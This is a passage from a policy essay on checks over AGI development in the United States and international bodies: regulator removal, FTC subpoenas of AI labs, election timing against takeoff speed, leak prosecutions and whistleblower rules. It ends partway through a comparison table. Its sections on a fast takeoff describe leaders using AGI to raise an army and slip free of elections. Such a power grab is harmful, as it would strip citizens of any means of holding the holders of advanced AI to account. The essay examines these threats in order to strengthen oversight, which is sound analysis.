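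Some parts of the bills depend less on the president. People harmed by a model could sue its developer under the SAFE AI Act without an agency's permission. The FRONTIER Act that Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July would have required the largest developers to undergo independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A president cannot dismiss a private auditor, but an agency that licenses auditors can withdraw the licence. Auditors also have a reason to be lenient if the company picks and pays them.

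The July bill also aimed to replace differing state rules with a national standard. None of the December proposals would override stronger state laws. This matters for independence because a president cannot dismiss a state's attorney general. California's attorney general, for example, can seek penalties from large AI developers that break the state's 2025 law on frontier AI safety. The states could do little about a project run by the federal government, since the Constitution generally prevents them from regulating federal operations.

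### The FTC investigates the laboratories

The FTC is already using its older powers on AI companies. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI as part of an investigation, begun that summer, into possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

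Part of this is what a regulator ought to do. AI companies make public promises about safety that outsiders can rarely check. The FTC can compel the companies to hand over internal records and sue those whose promises turn out to be deceptive. The FTC did not need a new law or a leak to start.

The same investigation can also put pressure on a company. Anthropic said the inquiry could impose significant costs and lead to changes in how its models are designed. Two courts had already disagreed about whether the Pentagon blacklisted the company in retaliation for its criticism. The FTC's inquiry may have nothing to do with that dispute, and the subpoena to OpenAI suggests a wider purpose. But if the White House did want to punish Anthropic, it could now tell the commissioners to press harder, or to stop once the company gave way, and dismiss any who refused. The two Democratic commissioners,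 with access to the file, would have been best placed to tell the public if the case looked like a pretext, but Trump dismissed both in March 2025.

Commissioners whom the president can't fire at will could also abuse an investigation, and voters would find it harder to get rid of them. But when FTC commissioners had that protection, a president who wanted to use the agency against a company would have had to persuade people who could refuse and keep their jobs.

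### The inspectors general

Inspectors general investigate waste and abuse inside federal departments and report to both the head of the department and Congress. They would matter particularly in a classified AGI project because they can see secret records and can investigate without anyone bringing a lawsuit. On 24 January 2025, four days after returning to office, Trump dismissed about 17 of them by email, including the one at the Defense Department.

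The inspectors general never had for-cause protection. The law required only that the president give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each dismissal, and Trump gave neither. Eight of those he dismissed sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes, of the federal district court in Washington, called the violation "obvious" but declined to reinstate them, because Trump could send the notice and dismiss them again 30 days later.

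A duty to explain is weak if breaking it has no consequence. After *Slaughter*, a president could also argue that even a 30-day wait interferes with the power to dismiss at will.

### What Congress can still build

Congress can still decide how an agency must act, even if it cannot protect the agency's leaders from removal. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests several ways to do this, including requiring a quorum (a minimum number of members for any decision) and supermajority votes.

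If a five-member AI commission had three members from the president's party and needed four votes to approve a model, at least one opposition member would have to agree. The president could dismiss both opposition members, but the remaining three could approve nothing until the Senate confirmed replacements, so dismissal would no longer be a quick way to get a favoured model approved.

This works only if the law forbids companies to release a model without approval, as the MONITOR Act would. If companies may release any model the commission does not block, a president who wants no regulation can dismiss enough members to paralyse it. The National Labor Relations Board, which decides disputes between workers and employers, lacked a quorum for most of 2025 after Trump dismissed one of its members. Requiring four votes also makes it harder to stop a dangerous model quickly, and the delay could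 be harmful in a takeoff.

Senate confirmation gives legislators some influence over who runs a regulator, and more if the regulator is an independent commission than if it has a single head inside the Commerce Department. A president can often fill a vacant department post with an acting official for months, but the law on acting officials does not cover members of independent commissions. A Senate controlled by the president's party may still confirm anyone the president nominates.

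Procedural duties can help the courts. Gaps in the Pentagon's paperwork, for example, helped Anthropic win its case in California. Congress could require the regulator to record its test results before political officials see them, show a company the evidence against its model, and publish reasons for each decision. It could also provide that a decision has no effect until the regulator has completed these steps, which would avoid the weakness in the law on inspectors general.

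Congress can also appoint its own investigators. Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its functions, and earlier rulings treat gathering information as one of them. The model is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Its head, the comptroller general, serves for 15 years, and only Congress can remove him. A similar office, with technical staff who hold security clearances, could examine government AI projects and private laboratories if a statute gave it access.

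An audit office whose head Congress can remove could not block a model. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that Congress may not give executive power to an official whom Congress can remove, so the comptroller general could not order budget cuts. The auditors could supply the information, but someone else would have to impose the penalty. For a publicly funded project, Congress could impose one itself by releasing each year's money only after a completed audit.

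## Can elections constrain a government while AI advances quickly?

When the Supreme Court let the president dismiss regulators, it relied on voters to hold the president responsible for what regulators do. Elections restrain a government in two ways. Voters can remove leaders who have governed badly, and leaders who expect to face voters may govern better. Removal works only if the vote comes early enough for a new government to change something and voters know roughly what the old one did. The expectation of a vote can restrain leaders years in advance, but only if they believe that the vote will take place, that voters will have learned of any abuse by then, and that losing would mean leaving office.

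Elections also constrain leaders only if they have something to lose. The US Constitution lets nobody be elected president more than twice, so Donald Trump cannot run in 2028, though he may care about his party's chances. Leaders who expected AGI to give them overwhelming power before the next election would have even less reason to worry about the result. Forethought argues that after a large enough takeoff, the first project to build AGI might automate nearly the whole economy, raise its own army and disarm other states without bloodshed. If it did, its leaders could choose whether to accept the result of a later election.

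### The odds of an election in time

Americans elect the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate every 24 months. If a takeoff begins at a random moment and lasts *T* months, up to 24, the chance that it includes a congressional election is *T*/24, and the chance that it includes a presidential election is *T*/48. New members of Congress take office about two months after the election, and a new president about two and a half months after. They take office before the takeoff ends only if the election falls within its first *T* − 2 months for Congress or *T* − 2.5 months for the president.

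| Length of takeoff | Congressional election during it | New Congress in office before it ends | Presidential election during it | New president in office before it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 25% | 17% | 12.5% | 7% |
| 12 months | 50% | 42% | 25% | 20% |
| 18 months | 75% | 67% | 37.5% | 32% |
| 24 months | 100% | 92% | 50% | 45% |

Secrecy lowers these odds. If the public learns of a six-month takeoff only after three months, a congressional election must fall within a single month to be useful, and the chance of that is about 4 per cent. The same president could also veto a new Congress's bills. Outgoing officials keep all their powers until their successors take office.

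In a parliamentary system, a vote of no confidence can bring down the government at any time. British MPs defeated James Callaghan's government by one vote on 28 March 1979, and the country elected a new government on 3 May. But legislators make the decision, so a government with a secure majority survives unless its own members rebel. Germany's parliament can remove a chancellor only by electing a successor in the same vote. Britain's prime minister can also call an early election, perhaps just after an AI breakthrough has made the government popular.

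An international project would involve more elections than a national one. The nine founders in Forethought's Intelsat plan elect their legislatures every two to five years. If each legislature serves its full term and the election dates are independent, there is about a 76 per cent chance that at least one founder holds an election during a six-month takeoff. But that election would change only one government on the board, and probably not the American one, which would dominate routine decisions.

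### How long might a takeoff last?

Forecasters disagree about how quickly AI will advance, partly because they measure from different starting points. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025), in Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, measured from the point when AI can do all the work of AI research. Assuming that the supply of chips stays fixed and only the software improves, they gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would make more than three years of progress, at recent rates, in less than one year, and a 20 per cent chance that it would make more than ten years of progress in that time.

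In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which the takeoff, from the full automation of coding to superintelligence, happens during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent. They also changed their model to allow for the time needed to train a new system before better software has any effect, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model.

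METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI, investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It found that the company's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably accounts for most of the current acceleration.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more productive research labour must be for better research alone to double the pace of AI progress. Ajeya Cotra is on METR's staff but did not take part in the investigation. Capabilities depend on chips as well as research, so discoveries would have to arrive two to three times as fast. Discoveries in turn depend on both experiments and researchers' labour. If the two matter equally and the computing for experiments has not grown any faster,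 labour must be four to nine times as productive. Easy ideas also run out sooner, so Cotra settles on roughly ten times, though this estimate is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts within days. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows the work. They mean roughly that a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on the best human team without AI. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. These estimates are hurried. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of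 a speed-up this large by November below 4 per cent, and its members do not yet know why their model was wrong. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the revision goes a little too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, and warns that small differences in acceleration can move such dates a long way.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures AI doing AI research more directly. In each of its eight open-ended research tasks, one model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran them. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same limits, and the best human attempt became the standard. The experts needed 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. This measure of efficiency has doubled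 about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before.

Other results from the same test are less dramatic. The quality of the models' final results, ignoring how much computing they used, doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' submissions and found no wholly new method. The tasks also came with quick, clear scores, which real research often lacks. Hiding the scoring from two models roughly halved their efficiency, though that trial was too small to be conclusive. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate into the AI Futures Project's model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, but they present this as a naive extrapolation.

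Sceptics expect bottlenecks because AI research could run short of data, chips for experiments, or human judgement in the parts of the work that AI does badly. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that an acceleration can sustain itself only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks, makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimated the actual gain at about 9 per cent, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. Below the threshold, progress would still need a growing supply of chips or researchers, so a takeoff would probably take years. But they calculated this in September, before METR's findings, and thought the effect was growing. Jaffe and Sherburn argue that better choice of experiments adds a second source of feedback, which could be enough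 to cross the threshold if AI ran the whole laboratory.

These differences of a few months matter because a takeoff may not start at a random point in the electoral cycle. The next congressional and presidential elections are both on 7 November 2028. A one-year takeoff that began at any time in 2027 would be over before the winners took office in January 2029. The slower takeoff that Lifland and Kokotajlo described in February 2026 would still be under way, and a new government would have about five months to influence it.

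### What voters did in November 2026

On 3 November 2026, some Americans voted directly on data centres, which AI depends on. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that CNBC counted 41 local measures in ten states, and that voters sided against the centres in nearly all of them. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers* (Capital B, 2026). Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

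Voters can evidently restrain AI companies when the question is specific and the drawbacks are visible where they live. Such votes make new computing capacity slower and more expensive to build. They don't affect a model that already runs elsewhere, and a federal project could build on federal land, where local rules have little force.

The congressional elections held the same day are harder to interpret, because a vote for a candidate covers every issue. The industry also spent heavily on the campaign. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised more than $100 million and opposed strict state AI laws. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour stronger safeguards. Many of Leading the Future's advertisements in the primaries were about immigration or loyalty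 to Trump and did not mention AI, so a candidate who won with their help could hardly claim that voters had endorsed an AI policy.

Voters also lacked the most important evidence about the pace of AI research. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November, two days after the polls closed. Even then, the report lacked most of the evidence that METR found most informative, which Anthropic had removed to keep it from competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the missing parts include the analysis of bottlenecks, which a voter would need to judge how long the takeoff might last. Cotra notes that in the same week, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for the sale of its shares that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress.

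The public learned this much because the company gave outsiders access and because American law requires businesses selling shares to describe their risks. A classified government project would not sell shares, so that requirement would not apply to it, and it could refuse to give METR access.

### Elections in wartime

A government racing to build AGI might argue that holding an election is too risky. The United States has held elections even during major wars. In August 1864, during the Civil War, Abraham Lincoln expected to lose. He wrote a memorandum promising to work with the president-elect to save the Union before the handover, and had his cabinet sign it unread. Union troops captured Atlanta in early September, and he won easily. His readiness to leave office is better evidence that the election constrained him than the fact that it was held.

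In 1944 Franklin Roosevelt won a fourth term from voters who knew nothing of the atomic bomb. Secrecy also restricted his opponent, Thomas Dewey, who had learned that the United States had been reading Japanese codes before the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. Dewey could have used this to accuse Roosevelt of ignoring warnings, but he kept quiet after General George Marshall asked him to, because the Japanese were still using some of the codes. An opposition candidate who knew of a dangerous flaw in a secret AI project could face a similar choice.

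Parliament's five-year term in Britain was due to end in November 1940, but MPs extended it by a year at a time until 1945, so the country went almost ten years without a general election. Parliament could still change the government during that time. Neville Chamberlain won a vote by 81 after a debate on the failed Norway campaign in May 1940, but so many of his own supporters voted against him or abstained that he resigned. Winston Churchill replaced him as prime minister two days after the vote. Voters removed Churchill at the next general election, in July 1945.

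An American president would find it harder to postpone a vote. Federal statutes fix the date of elections, so changing it takes an act of Congress, and the Constitution ends a president's term at noon on 20 January even if no election has been held. A losing president may still refuse to accept the result. In January 2021 Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol while Congress was certifying his defeat. Congress finished the count that night and Trump left office on schedule, but this depended on officials and security forces refusing to help him stay.

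### Would a slower takeoff restore the check?

On timing alone, elections could constrain a government if the AI takeoff were long enough. Any takeoff longer than 26 months would include a US congressional election and last until the winners took office. For a presidential election, the takeoff would have to last longer than about 50 months.

The speed of a takeoff is partly a political decision, and it would be made by the government that voters are supposed to restrain. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Nick Marsh, who has worked closely with the AI Futures Project, describes a "ten year takeoff" under an agreement to go slowly, chiefly between the United States and China. Each side would have to verify that the other was not secretly training more advanced models. Marsh prefers this scenario to the alternatives but considers it the least likely. If bottlenecks slowed the work instead,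 voters would gain the time without a negotiated agreement.

Extra time also does little to help voters who cannot see what is happening, and Marsh notes that much AGI development already takes place in secret. Even well-informed voters could underestimate what was coming. If an important ability doubled every three months for two years, it would grow 256-fold, with half of that growth in the last three months. Voters at an election halfway through would be judging systems with a sixteenth of the final ability, and most of the harm they needed to prevent might still seem speculative.

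Elections could end a slow takeoff. A ten-year agreement to keep AI progress slow would span five congressional elections and two or three presidential ones, and in each a candidate could promise that abandoning it would bring faster growth or victory over China.

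## Can journalists and insiders expose abuse in either kind of project?

Voters can punish an abuse only if they hear about it. If an AGI project were classified, the first news of an abuse would probably come from an employee. That person could complain through an official channel or go to a journalist, and the risks would depend on who employed them. American law strongly protects a newspaper that prints a secret, but gives very little protection to the official who supplied it. International organisations seldom have criminal penalties for leaks, but fewer journalists watch them, and staff who suffer retaliation have to rely on internal tribunals.

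### Printing a secret

On 13 June 1971 the New York Times began publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst who had worked on the study, had copied it. Two days later a judge ordered the newspaper to stop. On 30 June the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the Times could resume. The Court held that the government must meet a "heavy burden" to justify a prior restraint, which is an order that forbids publication in advance. Justices Potter Stewart and Byron White, two of the six, would have allowed such an order if publication were sure to cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage.

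In March 1979, a federal judge in Wisconsin found an article on how a hydrogen bomb works dangerous enough to stop *The Progressive*, a small magazine, from printing it. The article's author had pieced it together from interviews and public sources. The government dropped the case in September, after a newspaper printed similar information. The government had relied partly on the Atomic Energy Act, which treats the design of nuclear weapons as secret even when a private citizen works it out, and no comparable statute covers AI.

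An article explaining a secret training method would resemble the one on the hydrogen bomb, and a judge might well block it. A report that the president was using a model against political opponents would be much closer to the Pentagon Papers. If a leaked file contained both, an editor could report the abuse and leave out the method. The Pentagon Papers case took 17 days from the first article to the final ruling, so the courts could protect this kind of reporting even in a fast takeoff.

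### Prosecuting the source

The Espionage Act of 1917 makes it a crime to give national defence information to someone who is not entitled to it, with up to ten years in prison for each count. The government does not have to prove that a source meant to help an enemy, and the Act has no defence for people who expose wrongdoing. In May 1973 a judge dismissed the charges against Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked the Pentagon Papers, because of misconduct by the Nixon administration that included a burglary at his psychiatrist's office. Reality Winner, a contractor who sent a news website one secret report on Russian election hacking, was sentenced in 2018 to five years and three months in prison.

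U.S. prosecutors brought two leak cases in October 2026. On 5 October they charged James Comey, a former FBI director, over an alleged leak to the New York Times ten years earlier, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Former FBI director charged with leaking defense information* (2026). His lawyers say he is innocent. On 23 October the FBI arrested Ian Brinksman, a contractor with a top-secret clearance, whom it accuses of passing intelligence reports to a journalist. The Tracker's *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist* (2026) names the alleged recipient as Aída Chávez of *Capital & Empire*.

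The Act may also apply to publishers. Its main provisions cover anyone who passes on defence information, and one section expressly forbids publishing classified details of codes and communications intelligence. The government has never convicted a conventional news organisation under the Act. In 2019 it indicted Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, for disclosing classified information, but he reached a plea deal in 2024, so no court decided whether the prosecution violated freedom of the press, as Common Dreams notes. A judge would be unlikely to stop an editor from publishing a leaked document about an AGI project, but the editor might still be prosecuted afterwards.

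### Finding the source

In *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the Constitution gives journalists no right to withhold a source's name from a grand jury. Nearly every state has since given reporters some protection, but Congress has never passed a federal shield law. The House approved one, the PRESS Act, without opposition in January 2024, but the Senate did not vote on it. Justice Department rules had restrained prosecutors, but Attorney General Pam Bondi withdrew the strictest of them in April 2025.

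The Justice Department has since become much more aggressive. On 14 January 2026 the FBI searched the home of Hannah Natanson, a Washington Post reporter, and took her electronic devices. It was investigating Aurelio Luis Perez-Lugones, a Pentagon contractor charged with removing and keeping classified documents. In February Magistrate Judge William Porter decided that the court would search the devices itself. The Free Speech Center's *Judge bars government from wholesale search of Washington Post reporters seized devices* quotes him as writing that letting prosecutors do it would leave "the government's fox in charge of the Washington Post's henhouse". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Second judge maintains DOJ can't search data seized from Post reporter* (2026) reports that a second judge upheld the decision in May. Porter let the government keep whatever falls within the warrant, so Natanson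 did not get everything back.

In June the Justice Department withdrew subpoenas ordering reporters from the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal to testify before a grand jury. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said reporters were "not our targets" but that leak investigations would continue (Richer and Tucker, 2026, *Justice Department withdraws subpoenas that sought reporters' grand jury testimony, sources say*). In July the department withdrew three more subpoenas, over New York Times articles about a jet Qatar had given President Trump. The government admitted legal errors in that case (Sisak, Tucker and Neumeister, 2026, *Government withdraws subpoenas of 3 reporters for The New York Times*).

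The Justice Department has persisted with its subpoena of Matthew Cole, a freelancer who helped write a New York Times article about a failed Navy SEAL operation in North Korea. Prosecutors want his testimony and more than two years of his notes, according to Reuters' *US Justice Department subpoenas New York Times freelancer over North Korea story* (2026). A magistrate judge recommended in July that Cole be made to comply, and a district judge was due to hear the case on 19 November. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Trump administration targets yet another journalist's sources* reports that the government had also secretly obtained his phone records. Such records can identify a source even if the reporter refuses to.

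Private litigants can also demand that journalists name their sources. Yanping Chen, a scientist whom the FBI investigated but never charged, is suing the government for leaking information about her. She subpoenaed Catherine Herridge, who had reported on the investigation for Fox News in 2017. When Herridge refused to name her sources, a judge fined her $800 a day. An order in August 2026 suspended the fine while she asks the Supreme Court to hear her case. Stern (2026), in *Journalists Could Be Forced to Out Their Sources Unless the Supreme Court*, points out that Chen might win as little as $1,000. Stern works for a press freedom group and thinks the public interest in investigative reporting should prevail. But Chen has a reasonable claim too, because the leak may itself have been an abuse of power, and without the source's name she may be unable to prove that officials broke the law.

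Journalists have defeated or delayed most of these efforts. A source deciding whether to come forward would still see that the outcome depended on the judge, the prosecutor's mistakes and the reporter's willingness to pay fines.

### Access to the Pentagon

For decades, reporters with passes could walk the Pentagon's unclassified corridors unescorted, and they had desks there from the 1970s. In October 2025 the department announced that it might treat journalists as security risks if they "solicited" unauthorised information, which could include a public call for tips. Only one of the 56 outlets in the Pentagon Press Association agreed to sign an acknowledgement of the policy. The others handed in their passes, and the department gave new passes to outlets friendlier to the administration.

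The New York Times sued in December and won on 20 March 2026. Judge Paul Friedman found that the Department of Defense's policy aimed "to weed out disfavored journalists", and the department conceded that the regular presence of reporters with passes posed no security risk. The next working day, it issued a new policy that closed the journalists' workspace and barred them from the building unless they had an invitation and an escort. Friedman blocked this policy in April, but an appeals court let the escort rule stand while the case continued. The Times filed a second lawsuit, and on 30 June Friedman blocked the escort rule again (*The New York Times Company v. Department of Defense*, U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026).

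On 16 July the appeals court again sided with the Pentagon, by two votes to one. It thought an escort rule that applies to every journalist was probably too mild to count as retaliation against one newspaper (Singh, 2026, *US appeals court keeps in place Pentagon's escort policy for journalists*). The appeal had yet to be decided on its merits. By contrast, when the White House barred CNN, MS NOW and Politico, a judge blocked the ban in September and again in October (ABC News, 2026, *Federal judge grants preliminary injunction continuing to block Trump's media ban*). A government may therefore find it easier to restrict all journalists than to exclude its critics.

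No policy would allow reporters to be based at a secure AGI site, but the officials who supervised the project and the officers who used its models would work in places like the Pentagon. Journalists often learn that something is wrong through casual conversation, long before anyone gives them a document, and few officials will talk that openly with an escort present.

### From leak to statute

After Edward Snowden disclosed the Verizon order in 2013, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) won its case on appeal and Congress passed a new law.

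| Date | Event | Days since the first article |
|---|---|---|
| 5 June 2013 | *The Guardian* publishes the order | 0 |
| 11 June 2013 | The ACLU sues | 6 |
| 16 December 2013 | In another case, a judge in Washington finds the programme probably unconstitutional | 194 |
| 27 December 2013 | A judge in New York dismisses the ACLU's case | 205 |
| 7 May 2015 | An appeals court rules that the law did not authorise the programme | 701 |
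| 2 June 2015 | President Obama signs the USA Freedom Act, which bans bulk collection of phone records | 727 |
| 29 November 2015 | The National Security Agency stops the collection | 907 |

Some legislators had known about the programme for years. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden publicly asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the agency collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir" and added "not wittingly". Wyden knew the answer was false but could not say so without disclosing a secret. Snowden's documents made an open debate possible. Congress had to hold one because the provision behind the programme was due to expire on 1 June 2015. Without that deadline, opponents of reform could have blocked a vote.

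An AGI project could change a great deal in the two years that Congress took to act. The ACLU sued within a week of the leak, and officials soon had to defend the programme in public. But the agency, which had been collecting the records since 2001, kept collecting them throughout those two years.

The disclosures also did damage. Snowden took far more than he needed to reveal the collection of Americans' phone records, and some of the published documents described spying on foreign targets, which is the agency's job. Prosecutors charged him in June 2013 with theft and two offences under the Espionage Act. He has lived in Russia since then, so no jury has heard the case. He said he had first raised concerns with colleagues and supervisors, but the agency said it had found only one relevant email, in which he asked about a legal training course. As a contractor, he would have had less protection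 than an employee if he had filed a formal complaint.

### Complaining through official channels

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 gives employees and contractors of American intelligence agencies a lawful way to send classified information to Congress. They first take an "urgent concern", such as a serious violation of the law, to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. If it does, the head of the agency has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects the complaint or passes it on inaccurately, the employee may go to the committees directly, but must first tell the agency head and follow instructions for contacting them securely. The Act did not originally forbid retaliation against whistleblowers.

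A complaint about President Trump tested this procedure in 2019. On 12 August a CIA officer reported that Trump was pressing Ukraine to investigate his political rival Joe Biden. Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, found the complaint credible and sent it to the acting director of national intelligence after 14 days. The acting director withheld it from Congress because Justice Department lawyers advised that the president's conduct was not an intelligence activity and so could not be an urgent concern. Atkinson told Congress on 9 September that a complaint existed, and the committees received the text on 25 September. The House impeached Trump in December, but the Senate acquitted him, and Trump dismissed Atkinson in April 2020.

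The channel worked within weeks, but it depended on an inspector general who was willing to contradict his superiors, and he lost his job. Congress has since given inspectors general more say over what counts as urgent, but government lawyers could still make a similar argument about AGI, especially if a president used a model through White House staff rather than an intelligence agency.

President Obama added protection against retaliation in October 2012, in Presidential Policy Directive 19. It forbids agencies to dismiss employees, demote them or withdraw their clearance for making a permitted disclosure to a supervisor, an inspector general or certain other officials. Congress put similar rules into law in 2014 and extended the protection against job retaliation to contractors in January 2018. The agency's own inspector general investigates complaints first. A dissatisfied employee can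 then ask for a panel of three inspectors general from other agencies, but the panel can only recommend a remedy to the agency's head.

None of these measures lets an intelligence employee ask a court to review the retaliation. Withdrawing a clearance is a particularly effective punishment, because nearly every job on a secret programme requires a clearance and, since *Egan*, judges have refused to examine the reasons for withdrawing it. Under the 2014 law, the employee can appeal within the executive branch and may recover the clearance and up to $300,000 in damages. The reviewers must defer heavily to the agency's view of the security threat. They have also been easier to intimidate since Trump dismissed inspectors general in 2025.

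Employees of ordinary defence contractors have stronger rights. They can report serious wrongdoing to an inspector general or any member of Congress, and if they get no relief, they can sue in federal court and ask for a jury. The law excludes disclosures about work for the intelligence agencies. An engineer who reported a fault in a model might therefore have a right to sue if the army had bought the model, but not if the National Security Agency had.

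### Inside the AI companies

The people who know most about frontier AI work for private companies, and for them contracts have been a greater obstacle to speaking out than the Espionage Act. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the requirement that May, after the press reported it, and let him keep the shares.

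Senator Charles Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with sponsors from both parties, and members of the House introduced a companion bill. It would cover current and former employees of AI companies, and the companies' independent contractors. They could tell regulators, the attorney general, Congress or the company's own managers about violations of federal law, serious dangers to the public, or security flaws that might let someone steal the technology. A worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department, and could sue in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. The remedies include reinstatement and double back pay, and companies could not make staff sign these rights away. If both houses do not pass the bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

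California's 2025 law on frontier AI already protects some insiders, but mainly employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A salesperson who discovered an illegal use of a model might not qualify. The federal bill is broader, though it is written for private employment. If the government hired the researchers and classified their work, they would come under the weaker rules for intelligence staff just as their work became more dangerous.

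### Complaining inside an international body

A policy that UN Secretary-General António Guterres issued in January 2017 and revised that November protects staff from retaliation for reporting misconduct. They may report to their managers, the UN's internal investigators or its Ethics Office, among others. The policy also protects staff who go outside the organisation, which can include going to the press, but only under strict conditions. The disclosure must be necessary to prevent a significant threat to public health or safety, serious damage to the UN's operations, or a violation of national or international law. The person may not accept payment for it and must have a good reason for not relying on internal channels. Fear of retaliation qualifies, as does a likelihood that someone will destroy the evidence, or an earlier internal report that brought no written reply about its status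 within six months.

Someone who suffers retaliation goes to the Ethics Office, which has 30 days after receiving the necessary information to decide whether there is a plausible case. If there is, investigators look into it, and the organisation must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. That standard is demanding, but the Ethics Office can only recommend a remedy, and it reports to the secretary-general.

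Staff can also challenge decisions about their own jobs before the UN Dispute Tribunal and then the UN Appeals Tribunal, which have both existed since 2009. The judges are independent of management and can cancel an unlawful decision. But when the decision concerns an appointment, promotion or dismissal, the UN may pay compensation instead of reversing it, normally no more than two years' net salary. Many other organisations, including the International Atomic Energy Agency and the European physics laboratory CERN, use the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, whose rulings are final. A new AGI body would have to accept one of these tribunals or set up its own.

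James Wasserstrom, an American who oversaw public companies for the UN mission in Kosovo, sought protection under the older version of the UN's whistleblower protection system. In 2007 he told investigators that he suspected senior UN officials of taking kickbacks over a planned power station. The mission closed his office, and UN police stopped him at the border and searched his home. The Ethics Office concluded in 2008 that he had not suffered retaliation. In 2012 the Dispute Tribunal found serious faults in how the office had handled his case, and in 2013 it awarded him $65,000 of the more than $3 million he had requested. The award included $15,000 for the UN's resistance to orders to produce documents. In 2014 the Appeals Tribunal cancelled all but that $15,000 because it held that the Ethics Office's conclusions are recommendations, which staff cannot challenge before a tribunal.

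In July 2014 Anders Kompass, a Swedish official at the UN human rights office in Geneva, gave French diplomats a confidential UN report in which children in the Central African Republic described sexual abuse by French and other peacekeepers. France opened an investigation. The UN suspended Kompass on 17 April 2015 for leaking the report, but within three weeks its Dispute Tribunal ordered it to lift the suspension. An independent panel found in December that the UN had failed the children and that Kompass had acted within his authority. Investigators cleared him in January 2016, and he resigned later that year, saying that those responsible for the failure had faced no consequences. French judges closed the criminal case in 2018 without sending anyone to trial.

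An American intelligence analyst who handed a secret report to French diplomats would have risked years in prison, and could not have asked a court to lift a suspension of their security clearance. Kompass was better protected under UN rules, though neither he nor Wasserstrom got much redress. Wasserstrom's case did cause trouble for the UN. In the early 2010s the US Congress began to make part of US contributions to UN bodies conditional on better whistleblower protection, so a member state's legislature pressed for a reform that UN staff could not have won by themselves.

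Staff like these usually cannot sue in a national court, because international organisations are immune from most lawsuits there. Journalists have the same difficulty. In 2018 the UN withdrew the accreditation of Matthew Lee, a persistent critic who ran the website Inner City Press. It cited his conduct and repeated breaches of its rules, while he called the decision retaliation. The UN's immunity meant that he could not sue it as the New York Times sued the Pentagon.

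Press scrutiny of an AGI body might depend on where it was based. The UN has a couple of hundred resident correspondents in New York, and the European Union has one of the world's largest press corps in Brussels. Only a few specialists and news agencies regularly cover the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna, except during a crisis. EU law also gives people a court-enforceable right to documents. In May 2025 the New York Times won a case over the European Commission's refusal to release text messages between its president and the head of the drug company Pfizer. The treaty for an AGI project could create a similar right, although members would insist on exceptions for security.

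| | US intelligence employee | UN staff member |
|---|---|---|
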